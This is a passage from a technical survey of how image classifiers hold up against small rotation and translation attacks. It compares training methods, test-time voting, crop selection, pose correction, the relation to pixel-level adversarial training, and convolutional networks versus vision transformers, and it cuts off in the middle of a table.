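Rotation-equivariant networks build rotation into the filters. Cohen and Welling's networks use rotated copies of each filter and are guaranteed to be equivariant only to quarter turns, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attack that searches rotations within ±30°. Harmonic networks use filters made from circular waves. In theory they are equivariant to rotation by any angle, but on a square pixel grid they are only approximately so. Exact invariance to large rotations can also be undesirable, because a classifier that is invariant to half turns can't distinguish a 6 from a 9.

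*Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) tested whether rotation-equivariant networks resist attacks by small rotations and translations. On CIFAR-10, a residual network with rotated filter copies was far less vulnerable to these attacks than an ordinary ResNet-44. Its test error was also lower, at 6.1 per cent compared with 8.9, which may explain some of the difference in vulnerability. Oriented response networks, which also use rotated filters, resisted rotation attacks better than an ordinary ResNet but did slightly worse against translation.

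On MNIST, the paper's score for sensitivity to the rotation angle was 0.28 for an ordinary convolutional network, 0.18 for one with quarter-turn copies and 0.12 for a harmonic network. Approximate equivariance between the exact angles therefore seems to help somewhat. However, the paper mainly measures the average fraction of attacks that fool a classifier, which can make a network look much more robust than its accuracy under the worst rotation and shift for each picture would.

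## Experiments with training and prediction: augmentation, worst-case training, voting and crop choice

Data augmentation can make a network more robust without changing its architecture. The simplest form adds randomly rotated and shifted copies of the training images. How much this helps depends heavily on the dataset.

### Random rotations and shifts in training

Engstrom and colleagues randomly rotated and shifted each training image anew every time it was used, within the limits of their grid search (30° and about a tenth of the image's width). They also tried rotations of up to 40° and shifts of up to 13 per cent, and trained some networks without the standard random crops.

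| Training | MNIST, grid | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random crops | – | 90.3% | 1.9% | 70.8% | 16.5% |
| Standard | 26.0% | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| Random, up to 30° | 95.8% | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Random, up to 40° | 97.0% | 88.8% | 61.7% | 66.2% | 33.9% |

Augmentation almost solved the problem on MNIST and helped a lot on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised grid accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 10 points. Ordinary random crops were far more useful there, since removing them nearly halved grid accuracy.

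The augmented ImageNet network was more accurate on randomly moved pictures (68.6 per cent) than on unmoved ones (66.0 per cent). The CIFAR-10 network showed a smaller difference in the same direction. A likely reason is that augmentation had made upright pictures without black corners rare in training.

### Why average-case training leaves worst cases

Augmentation minimises the average loss over the allowed transformations, whereas grid accuracy depends on the worst one. If 1 per cent of the possible transformations of a training picture fool the network, a random draw lands on one about once in every 100 passes through the training data, and the other 99 passes do little to correct the error. The average loss on the picture can therefore be very low even though an attacker can always find a transformation that works. On CIFAR-10, the augmented network had a random accuracy of 90.9 per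 cent but a grid accuracy of only 58.9 per cent.

Tolerance learned from augmentation may also fail to carry over to different kinds of pictures. Azulay and Weiss trained three ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10: one without augmentation, one on pictures randomly shrunk and placed on a black background, and one on pictures randomly enlarged and cropped. They then counted how often a one-pixel shift changed each network's answer. They found that augmentation made the answers steadier mainly for test pictures prepared in the same way as the training pictures, and saw no evidence that either augmented network had learned a general tolerance of shifts.

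The border experiments by Engstrom and colleagues support the same conclusion. A CIFAR-10 network trained on rotations and shifts with black fill had a grid accuracy of 59.9 per cent when tested with black fill and 40.6 per cent with reflection. A network trained with reflection scored 41.5 per cent with black fill and 54.0 per cent with reflection.

### Training on the worst of ten

A full grid search for every training picture would make training hundreds of times slower. Engstrom and colleagues instead used the worst-of-10 attack and updated the network on only the highest-loss version of each picture. This requires ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, so training takes about six times as long.

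When failures are rare, ten random rotations and translations of an image are nearly ten times as likely as one to include a failure. The misclassified version usually has the highest loss. Worst-case training uses the version with the highest loss, so the network trains on such failures far more often than with ordinary augmentation.

| Dataset and training | Clean | Grid shift | Grid rotation | Grid, both |
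|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 90.0% | 79.0% | 76.3% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.3% | 83.0% | 81.8% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 60.4% | 45.0% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random | 66.0% | 45.7% | 47.3% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst of ten | 76.1% | 61.2% | 61.1% | 52.8% |

On ImageNet, worst-of-10 training raised ResNet-50's grid accuracy by 21 points over standard training without lowering its clean accuracy. Most of the gain came from better robustness to rotation, since accuracy under the worst shift alone rose by less than a point.

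On ImageNet, training on random draws lowered clean accuracy by 10 points, while training on the worst of ten draws from the same range didn't lower it at all. This difference is hard to explain. The poor result for random augmentation may partly reflect the training settings, so it is weak evidence that augmentation can't help on large datasets. Widening the range to 40° in worst-of-10 training raised grid accuracy to 71.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 but lowered it to 50.2 per cent on ImageNet.

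### Penalising changes in the output

Worst-of-10 training rewards a correct answer on the most damaging version of a picture. Yang and colleagues added a penalty for giving different outputs to different versions of the same picture. In one form, the training objective is

L(f(x), y) + λ · max D(f(x′), f(x)) over all allowed versions x′ of x

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ:

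D(p′, p) = Σ p′ᵢ ln(p′ᵢ / pᵢ), summed over all classes i

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original picture and 0.6 on a rotated copy. It classifies both pictures correctly, but the penalty is still 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. The penalty is zero only when the network gives the same probabilities for both pictures.

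Finding the true maximum would be too slow, so Yang and colleagues approximated it with a single random draw, the worst of ten draws, or a five-step gradient attack. In some versions, they also replaced x with x′ in the first term. The table gives averages over five training runs of a ResNet-32.

| Training | SVHN, clean | SVHN, grid | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.5% | 18.9% | 92.1% | 9.5% |
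| Random draw | 94.0% | 82.6% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Worst of ten | 96.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Random draw, with penalty | 96.2% | 90.7% | 89.3% | 73.5% |
| Worst of ten, with penalty | 96.1% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| Gradient attack, with penalty | 96.1% | 92.4% | 90.0% | 78.9% |

The penalty with one random draw slightly outperformed worst-of-10 training without a penalty and took much less computation. Going from ten draws to twenty raised CIFAR-10 grid accuracy only from 77.3 to 77.5 per cent in one comparison. On CIFAR-100, a similar penalty combined with the gradient attack reached 52.6 per cent, compared with 38.2 for worst-of-10 training alone.

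Yang and colleagues chose λ by grid accuracy on the test images, which probably inflates their results slightly. But training with the penalty did better than training without it over a wide range of λ, so the choice of λ can't explain the whole gain.

A network with rotated and mirrored copies of each filter had a grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 16.9 per cent with standard augmentation and 71.6 per cent when training also included random rotations. An ordinary ResNet trained on random draws with the penalty did slightly better, so the training method mattered more here than the special filters.

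### When robustness costs no accuracy

Yang and colleagues prove that robustness to rotations and shifts need not reduce ordinary accuracy. They group pictures into sets, each containing the slightly rotated and shifted versions of one scene, and assume that all versions in a set share the same correct label. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one version and 0.6 on another, its worst-case loss depends on the 0.6. Using the output with 0.9 for both versions would lower both the worst-case loss and the average loss. A network with the lowest possible worst-case loss must therefore give every version in a set the same output, and it also has the lowest possible ordinary loss.

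The proof assumes unlimited data, sets that don't overlap, and a network flexible enough to represent any invariant function. It applies to the best possible network, which training may not find. On SVHN, combining the penalty with worst-of-10 training improved robustness and also raised clean accuracy from 95.5 to 96.1 per cent. Yang and colleagues point out that house numbers naturally appear at different angles, so tolerating rotation also helps on the ordinary test pictures. On CIFAR-10, however, clean accuracy fell by about 2 points.

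### Penalising changes in the evidence

A network could give the same answer to two versions of a picture for different reasons, for example by recognising a motorcycle in one and the road in the other. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, penalise such changes. They divide a picture into 16 regions and add the most informative ones first, until the chosen regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7. They then transform the picture and check whether the corresponding regions still come first. If q is a region's score, each comparison adds a penalty of

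max(0, q(other region) − q(corresponding region) + δ)

where δ is the margin by which the corresponding region should win. The penalty applies only to pictures that the network classifies correctly and confidently from a compact area.

The effect on ImageNet accuracy was small. For a ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 67.7 to 68.3 per cent under rotation and stayed at 72.6 per cent under shifts of the crop. For ConvNeXt-B, both figures fell slightly. Clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points for the ResNet-50 and 0.3 points for ConvNeXt-B. The shift and rotation figures are averages over ten crops and six rotations of between 15° and 45°, so they don't show whether the worst cases improved.

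The image regions used as evidence became much more consistent. In a test on a vision transformer, the overlap between the regions used before and after a mirror flip rose from 0.14 to 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match. The two tests used different networks, but the results suggest that more consistent evidence doesn't necessarily make predictions much more accurate.

### Voting over random transformations

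Some methods change how a trained network makes predictions without retraining it. Engstrom and colleagues classified several randomly transformed copies of each input image, with rotations of up to 15° and shifts of up to 5 per cent, and took the most common label.

| Network | Clean | Clean, voting | Grid | Grid, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 98.7% | 26.0% | 18.8% |
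| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 80.4% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 73.2% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten (40°) | 91.0% | 93.4% | 71.2% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet, worst of ten (30°) | 76.1% | 74.9% | 52.8% | 56.5% |

Voting helps when most of the transformed copies get the right label. Suppose 11 independent votes decide between two labels. The majority is right 99 per cent of the time if each vote has an 80 per cent chance of being right, but only 25 per cent of the time if each has a 40 per cent chance. Real votes aren't independent, since all the copies come from one picture, but voting still tends to make the more likely label even more likely to be chosen.

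The angles that cause errors on ImageNet pictures lie in scattered groups, so a small extra rotation often moves a picture to an angle the network classifies correctly. But if an attacker has rotated the picture by 30°, some of the copies used for voting will be rotated by up to 45°. A network that has never trained on rotated pictures may get most of those wrong, which could explain why voting lowered the standard MNIST network's accuracy. After worst-of-10 training with the 40° range, voting raised MNIST grid accuracy from 97.9 to 98.5 per cent.

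Randomness can also help the attacker. If the system draws new transformations for every query and the vote fails 0.1 per cent of the time, a picture has only a 46 per cent chance of being classified correctly on all 775 queries of the grid search. Later methods use similar random sampling to obtain statistical guarantees.

### Choosing the crop from the picture

Shifman and Weiss classify each picture from a single crop. Their method scores every k × k crop of an n × n picture with a fixed formula and gives the classifier only the crop with the highest score. That crop must also score higher than its eight neighbours and can't lie at the edge of the range of positions. If the picture shifts by one pixel, nearly all the same crops are still available in new places, with the same pixels and therefore the same scores. The classifier therefore usually receives exactly the same crop as before.

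The formula can work without locating the object. One version multiplies the pixels by a fixed set of random weights, adds the products, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. Another uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to a bright area surrounded by darker ones.

Shifman and Weiss prove a limit on how often an adversary can change the answer with crop shifts of up to Δ pixels. If the highest-scoring crop is equally likely to be anywhere in the picture, the probability is at most

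1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

The proof works by counting crops, of which a 256-pixel picture contains 107 × 107 at a size of 150 pixels. If the picture can shift by one pixel in any direction, 109 × 109 different crops appear in at least one version, and 105 × 105 appear in all of them. If the best of the 109 × 109 crops is one that appears in every version, the method selects it whatever the shift. The probability of this is (105/109)², or about 93 per cent.

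This guarantee is about the average picture and doesn't identify which pictures are safe. Real scoring formulas satisfy the assumption only approximately. A smaller crop gives a stronger guarantee but leaves out more of the picture. For a 224-pixel picture and one-pixel shifts, the guaranteed share is 91 per cent with 140-pixel crops and 73 per cent with 200-pixel crops.

Shifman and Weiss tested 140-pixel crops, which cover 39 per cent of the picture's area. The table shows results for the Mexican hat version when an adversary chooses the shift. DINOv2 is a large vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled pictures.

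| Classifier | Accuracy | Same label, 1 pixel | Same label, 9 pixels | Same nearest neighbour, 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| DINOv2, crop selection | 82.4% | 98.8% | 89.5% | 95.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 89.8% | 75.2% | 59.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T, crop selection | 72.9% | 97.9% | 83.0% | 94.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 94.4% | 85.7% | 65.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L, crop selection | 78.9% | 98.5% | 87.4% | 95.0% |

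Crop selection made the features much steadier but lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy by about 5 points. These figures don't show whether worst-case accuracy improved, because a label can stay the same and still be wrong. If the accuracy and label figures for DINOv2 describe the same pictures, its worst-case accuracy under one-pixel shifts is between 77.6 and 84.1 per cent without crop selection and between 81.2 and 82.4 per cent with it. These ranges overlap, so either version could be better. The benefit is clearer for systems that use the features directly, such as image search.

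If crops can wrap around the edges, every cyclic shift by whole pixels produces the same set of crops, so the prediction can't change. DINOv2 kept an accuracy of 83.9 per cent in this setting without retraining. Neither guarantee covers rotations or shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

### Estimating and undoing the pose

A system can also estimate how far a picture is rotated and turn it back before classifying it. This approach, canonicalization, has a forerunner in the spatial transformer networks of Jaderberg and colleagues. If c(x) is the estimated rotation of picture x, the classifier receives c(x)⁻¹x, the picture with that rotation undone. Suppose that rotating the picture by g changes the estimate by the same amount, so that c(gx) = g c(x). Then

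c(gx)⁻¹ gx = c(x)⁻¹ g⁻¹ gx = c(x)⁻¹ x

The classifier receives the same picture whatever the value of g. As with crop selection, the answer stays the same as long as the estimate is consistent, but the answer is more likely to be correct if the picture ends up upright.

In *CP²*, van der Linden, Timans and Bekkers (2025) placed a small correction network in front of an unchanged CIFAR-100 classifier. Random rotations in steps of 45° reduced the classifier's accuracy from 71.7 to 33.7 per cent. The correction network raised it to 63.9 per cent, compared with 60.8 per cent for a classifier trained on the same rotations, but lowered accuracy on upright pictures to about 65 per cent. A correction network built only for quarter turns reached 48.2 per cent under the 45° steps, so the designer has to know which rotations to expect.

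Other versions need less training or none. *RECON* (2025) trains its corrector separately from the classifier, so the corrector can work with any classifier for the same kind of picture. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) reports a method that needs no training and outperforms a trained corrector. On CIFAR-10 with 45° steps, that trained corrector gave a ResNet-50 95.1 per cent accuracy, close to the 95.9 per cent possible when the system is given the true angle. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) searches for the transformation that makes a picture look most like the training data.

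Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, estimate rotation, scale and shear separately and keep each within fixed limits. Their corrector, placed in front of an unchanged vision transformer, raised accuracy on rotated digits from 53.0 to 96.1 per cent but lowered it on ordinary digits by about 2 points. In the worst case, the digit 2, it corrected 4,510 of 4,991 wrong answers but made 372 of 4,297 right answers wrong.

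The corrector's advantage over augmentation was smaller on randomly rotated, scaled and sheared photographs of moths. On one collection, accuracy was 90.2 per cent with standard training, 95.1 with augmentation and 96.5 with the corrector. On a small set of breast ultrasound images, the corrector lowered accuracy from 92.3 to 84.7 per cent or less. Schmidt and colleagues also found that the corrector sometimes predicted almost the same correction for every picture.

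All these results are averages, mostly over large rotations. Yang and colleagues tested pose correction against a grid search of rotations up to 30° and shifts up to 3 pixels. They trained one network to estimate the rotation and shift of each attacked picture, then used the estimate to reverse them before a second network classified the picture. Accuracy under this attack on CIFAR-10 was 43 to 45 per cent, lower than the 58.3 per cent that the same kind of classifier achieved without correction.

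The estimates themselves were fairly good. When Yang and colleagues subtracted the estimated movement from the attacker's and applied only the difference to the original picture, grid accuracy rose to 83–84 per cent. A real system can't do this because it receives only the picture the attacker has already moved. Moving that picture again blurs it further, can add more black at the edges, and can't restore anything that left the frame the first time.

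## Whether training against pixel perturbations helps

Most research on adversarial robustness trains networks on pictures with small changes to pixel values, rather than on rotated and shifted pictures. This training makes networks much harder to fool with small pixel changes, but their accuracy under the worst rotation and shift usually stays very low.

### Why the L∞ limit excludes a one-pixel shift

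Like worst-of-10 training, adversarial training against L∞ attacks uses a damaging version of each picture. The usual way to find one is called projected gradient descent. It starts by adding a small random change to every pixel. It then computes the gradient of the loss and moves each pixel up or down by a fixed step, whichever raises the loss. Any pixel that ends up more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit. After several such rounds, the network trains on the result with the correct label. In symbols, training looks for the network f that minimises the average of

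max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A common limit on the change to each pixel in CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the row 0 0 1 1 moves one place to the right, it becomes 0 0 0 1, so the third pixel changes by 1, about 32 times the limit. With bilinear interpolation, a shift of t pixels changes that pixel by t, so the limit allows a shift of about 0.03 pixels. The usual MNIST limit of 0.3 allows a shift of 0.3 pixels.

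In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) scaled, rotated and shifted every CIFAR-10 test image, and none of the resulting images stayed within the usual Lp limits. L∞ training could still help indirectly if it produced features that are also robust to movement.

### Rotation and shift accuracy of L∞-trained networks

Engstrom's group, Rowe's group, and Tramèr and Boneh (*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, 2019) have tested whether training against pixel perturbations helps against rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels. The table shows accuracy under grid search. The L∞-trained figures for Tramèr and Boneh are derived from their published averages.

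| Dataset and source | Standard training | L∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues | 26.0% | 1.2% |
| MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| MNIST, Rowe and colleagues | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh | 5.9% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Rowe and colleagues | 25.9% | 15.5–18.5% |

The large fall in the first row comes from shifts. L∞ training lowered that network's accuracy under the worst shift from 89.8 to 34.1 per cent, but slightly raised its accuracy under the worst rotation, from 71.0 to 72.0. The other two standard MNIST networks already failed on nearly every digit, so their accuracy could hardly fall further. The first row is therefore weak evidence that L∞ training generally makes networks more vulnerable to shifts and rotations.

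On CIFAR-10, L∞ training raised grid accuracy by about 3 points in two experiments and lowered it by 7 to 10 points in the third. Rowe and colleagues searched 300 combinations instead of 775, which may partly explain why their figures are higher overall.

L∞ training also lowers clean accuracy, which complicates the comparison. In Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, clean accuracy fell from 92.6 to 80.2 per cent. Among the pictures that each network initially classified correctly, the standard network was still correct on 71 per cent after the worst shift, and the L∞-trained network on 74 per cent. After the worst rotation, the shares were 27 and 26 per cent. By this measure, L∞ training made almost no difference to robustness against shifts alone or rotations alone.

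None of these L∞-trained networks came near the 69 per cent that worst-of-10 training achieved on CIFAR-10. Training on rotations and shifts doesn't protect against pixel attacks either. One of Rowe and colleagues' networks, trained this way, had 82.0 per cent accuracy under grid search but 0.0 per cent under a strong pixel attack.

### Attacks that combine movement and pixel changes

An attacker can also rotate and shift a picture and then alter its pixels. Engstrom and colleagues found that the accuracy losses from the two attacks roughly add up. If rotating and shifting alone lowers accuracy by 20 points and changing pixels alone lowers it by 30, the combined attack lowers it by about 50.

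Figures from Rowe and colleagues let us check this on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that, like the method of Yang and colleagues, penalises changes in the output. The last column shows what the accuracy would be if the losses were additive.

| Attacks used in training | Clean | Pixel attack | Grid | Combined | If additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes only | 84.9% | 53.0% | 18.5% | 3.5% | 0% |
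| The worse of pixel changes or movement | 84.7% | 50.7% | 77.4% | 14.3% | 43% |
| Movement followed by pixel changes | 82.8% | 39.8% | 68.0% | 19.4% | 25% |
| A random choice of pixel changes, movement or both | 83.7% | 49.5% | 76.0% | 35.3% | 42% |

Adding the losses gives a fair estimate for some networks but is badly wrong for the one in the second row. That network resisted each attack about as well as the one in the last row, yet its accuracy under the combined attack was 21 points lower. Resisting each attack separately therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will resist both together. The true combined accuracies may be lower still, because the attack altered pixels only in the version of each picture that the grid search had picked.

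Combining movement with pixel changes can lower accuracy more than using either alone, even when the attacker has to split a fixed overall limit between them. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker use, for example, half of the allowed movement and half of the allowed pixel change. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against both, accuracy was 65.7 per cent when the attacker chose one type for each picture and 56.0 per cent when the attacker could mix them. Mixing two kinds of pixel attack had a much smaller effect, lowering another network's accuracy from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent.

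### Moving the perturbation instead of the picture

In August 2025, Amerehi and Healy's *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations* applied small transformations to the adversarial perturbation rather than to the picture. The perturbation came from the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that computes the gradient once and changes every pixel by ε in the damaging direction. Transforming this pattern slightly before adding it to the picture defeated models that had seemed robust to much stronger attacks such as AutoAttack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes AutoAttack as a widely adopted benchmark and found that it pushed nearly all models without robust training below 10 per cent accuracy.

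A spatial attack applies a transformation T to the image x and gives the classifier T(x), whereas this one applies T only to the perturbation δ and gives the classifier x + T(δ). Suppose a row of pixels is 0.2 0.2 0.8 0.8 and the perturbation is +0.03 −0.03 −0.03 +0.03. Moving the perturbation one place to the right and filling the gap with zero gives the row 0.20 0.23 0.77 0.77. The edge stays where it was, and no pixel changes by more than 0.03. Moving the row itself one place to the right would change the third pixel by 0.6.

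Shifting or rotating the pattern only moves and averages its values, so the changes stay within the original L∞ limit. A network that classified pictures correctly under every change within that limit would also resist this attack. The result suggests that standard tests had overestimated the models' resistance to pixel changes. It is not evidence about rotated or shifted pictures. The abstract gives no accuracy figures. The paper's keywords include adversarial purification, a defence that cleans a picture before classifying it, so some of the defeated models may not have relied on adversarial training.

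### Theoretical arguments for a conflict

Some researchers argue that the two kinds of robustness conflict. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1. Each example has one strong feature that usually matches the label and many weak ones that correlate only slightly with it. With 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, their sum has the same sign as the label about 98 per cent of the time.

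An attacker who changes every feature by 0.04 can reverse the lean of all the weak features but hardly affects the strong one. An attacker who moves the features can't change the sum of the weak ones but can hide the strong one among them. A classifier has to rely on one kind of evidence or the other. Tramèr and Boneh prove that its average error over the two attacks is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N)

where N is the number of positions that the strong feature can reach. As N grows, the classifier can do no better than guessing. The proof needs weak features that are interchangeable and a single strong feature that movement can hide. In photographs, the arrangement of pixels matters, and an object usually has many recognisable parts.

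Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, study random movement instead of the worst case. In their version, the weak features form a pattern that movement disrupts, while the strong feature stays in place and matches the label with probability p. If a classifier's accuracy under pixel attack is a, its accuracy under random movement is at most

(1 − a) · p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.6, a classifier with 50 per cent accuracy under pixel attack can have at most 75 per cent under movement. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the two accuracies can't both be high, but this holds only if the strong feature is unreliable. For p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time under either attack, which is exactly what the formula allows. The proof extends an earlier limit on ordinary accuracy, and the same formula applies to unmoved examples,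 so it doesn't show a conflict specific to movement.

### Shift invariance and pixel robustness

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) argues that shift invariance can make a network easier to fool with pixel changes. Its simplest example has one picture per class: a white dot (pixel value 1) and a black dot (−1), each on a grey background (0). A linear classifier that uses only the dot's pixel fails once an attacker changes that pixel by 1. A linear classifier that is invariant to cyclic shifts must weight every pixel equally, so it can use only the total brightness.

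In a 28 × 28 picture, an attacker can cancel the white dot's contribution to the total by subtracting 1/784 from every pixel. The L2 size of this change is √784 × 1/784 = 1/28, or about 0.036. For a picture with d pixels, the size is 1/√d, so larger pictures are easier to attack. Singla and colleagues prove the same result for a two-layer convolutional network of unlimited width trained on one picture and its negative. Ordinary trained networks behaved similarly in the dot example.

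The effect depends on the data, however. Singla and colleagues compared shift-invariant convolutional networks with fully connected ones, which have a separate weight for every pixel. On random patterns, fooling the convolutional network took an average L2 change of 0.03, compared with 0.11 for the fully connected one. On patterns made of waves, it took 0.27 for the convolutional network and 0.13 for the fully connected one. A shifted wave is a combination of waves already in its class, so a shift-invariant classifier doesn't have to discard as much useful information.

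In their best-controlled test on real images, they changed only the amount of cyclic padding in a one-layer MNIST network. More padding raised consistency under shifts from 18 to 98 per cent and made the network easier to fool with pixel changes. The evidence from larger networks is weaker. On ImageNet, AlexNet was the least consistent convolutional network under shifts (78 per cent, against more than 85 for the others) and the most resistant to pixel attacks, but it differs from the others in many other ways.

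### How large the conflict is in practice

Kamath and colleagues trained a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested it with pixel changes of up to 8/255 and random rotations of up to 180°.

| Training | Clean | Pixel attack | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| Random rotations | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| Pixel attacks | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Both together | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
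| Rotations first, then both with rising difficulty | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

Training on pixel attacks alone hardly changed accuracy under rotation. But other tests by Kamath and colleagues suggest that robustness to pixel changes conflicts with robustness to movement. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained against larger pixel changes kept the same label less often when a picture was moved at random.

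The conflict between robustness to pixel perturbations and robustness to rotations is clearest when one network has to learn both. Adding rotations to pixel training lowered accuracy under pixel attack by 12 points and clean accuracy by 25 points. Raising the difficulty gradually recovered part of both losses and improved accuracy under rotation, so some of the conflict came from the training method. When rotation training followed pixel training as a separate stage, accuracy under pixel attack fell back to zero.

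Handling rotations of up to 180° is demanding, and less accuracy is lost when the range is only ±30°. The network that Rowe and colleagues trained on a random choice of attacks scored 3.6 points lower under pixel attack than their pixel-trained network, and 6 points lower under grid search than their movement-trained one. Tramèr and Boneh found that training against both attacks usually added 5 to 10 points of error. Accuracy stays well above the near-chance level that the artificial task predicts, so real pictures must contain features that survive both attacks.

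The evidence suggests that robustness to pixel perturbations and robustness to small rotations and translations are more independent than conflicting. Training against one kind of attack doesn't reliably protect against the other, but a single network can learn to resist both with a moderate loss of performance. The size of that loss depends on how far the images are rotated or shifted and on the training method. The training experiments date from 2022 or earlier and mostly use small images, so the loss could differ for newer robust models.

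## Convolutional networks and vision transformers compared

Researchers first expected convolutional networks to be shift invariant because these networks slide small filters over a picture. Vision transformers don't do this, but neither kind of network has consistently done better in tests of small shifts and rotations. The two kinds are hard to compare because they usually also differ in training data, size and training method.

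### How a vision transformer processes a picture

The transformer first cuts the picture into square patches. With 16-pixel patches, a 224 × 224 picture gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them. Each colour patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which the network multiplies by learned weights to produce a list of features called a token. The weights are the same for every patch.

A single row of pixels can illustrate how a shift affects the tokens. In this example, the patches are four pixels wide, the weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the shift is cyclic.

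| Shift to the right | Patches | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 0 1 1 and 0 1 0 0 | 7 and 2 |
| One pixel | 0 0 0 1 and 1 0 1 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Four pixels | 0 1 0 0 and 0 0 1 1 | 2 and 7 |

A shift by a whole patch only reorders a vision transformer's tokens, but a one-pixel shift changes the content of every patch. With 16-pixel patches, a horizontal one-pixel shift makes each patch lose one column of pixels and gain another, and the other 15 columns are multiplied by different weights. The patches stay intact only if the horizontal and vertical shifts are both multiples of 16 pixels, which is true of one in 256 whole-pixel shifts.

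The next step adds position information, because the later layers would otherwise treat the tokens as an unordered set. The original vision transformer learns a different position code for each place in the grid and adds it to the token there. Even a 16-pixel shift then changes the tokens, since each patch receives the code for its new place. Other transformers use relative codes, which depend only on the distance and direction between two patches. Michaeli and Soudry point out that relative codes can preserve shifts by whole patches but not smaller ones, because smaller shifts still change the patch contents.

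The network then combines information across patches through attention. It multiplies the tokens by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for each patch. If the rows of Q, K and V contain these lists and d is the length of a query, the output is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of patches, which is high when the query of one matches the key of the other. Softmax turns each patch's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The patch's new token is the weighted average of all the values.

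Without position encodings, attention's output shifts by the same amount as its input when the input is shifted cyclically by whole patches, because the scores and values only move to new positions. This doesn't hold exactly for shifts of a fraction of a patch, because softmax applies an exponential function to the scores between patches, and nonlinear functions of this kind don't commute with fractional shifts.

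The transformer alternates many times between attention and a small network that processes each token separately. The small network's nonlinear function, GELU, is similar to ReLU but smooth, and it also creates fine detail that causes aliasing. Normalisation layers add further error because they rescale each token by a different amount.

Many transformers also have a class token, which starts from learned values instead of a patch. It gathers information from the patches through attention, and the last layer computes the class scores from it. The class token has no location in the image, so shifting the image doesn't move it, but its content depends on patch tokens that the shift has changed.

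Relative position codes don't stop a network from learning where each patch is. *What DINO Saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) used a linear formula to predict each patch's coordinates from its final features, on microscope images with no preferred direction. It scored the predictions by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. DINOv3, which uses relative codes, scored 0.97, and a small DINOv2 with absolute codes scored 0.86. A transformer trained on ImageNet labels also had absolute codes but scored only 0.07, so the training method seems to have mattered more than the type of code in these models. These scores don't measure how often a shift changes a model's answer.

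### Crop shifts on large pretrained models

Shifman and Weiss compared convolutional networks and transformers on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, chosen so that the object stayed inside every crop. OpenCLIP was trained on 2 billion image-caption pairs, and DINOv2 on a very large collection of unlabelled pictures. The ResNet, ConvNeXts and plain vision transformer (ViT) had ordinary supervised training on ImageNet. The table shows how often the label and the nearest neighbour stayed the same after a one-pixel crop shift, either random or chosen by an adversary.

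| Model | Same label, random | Same label, worst | Same neighbour, random | Same neighbour, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
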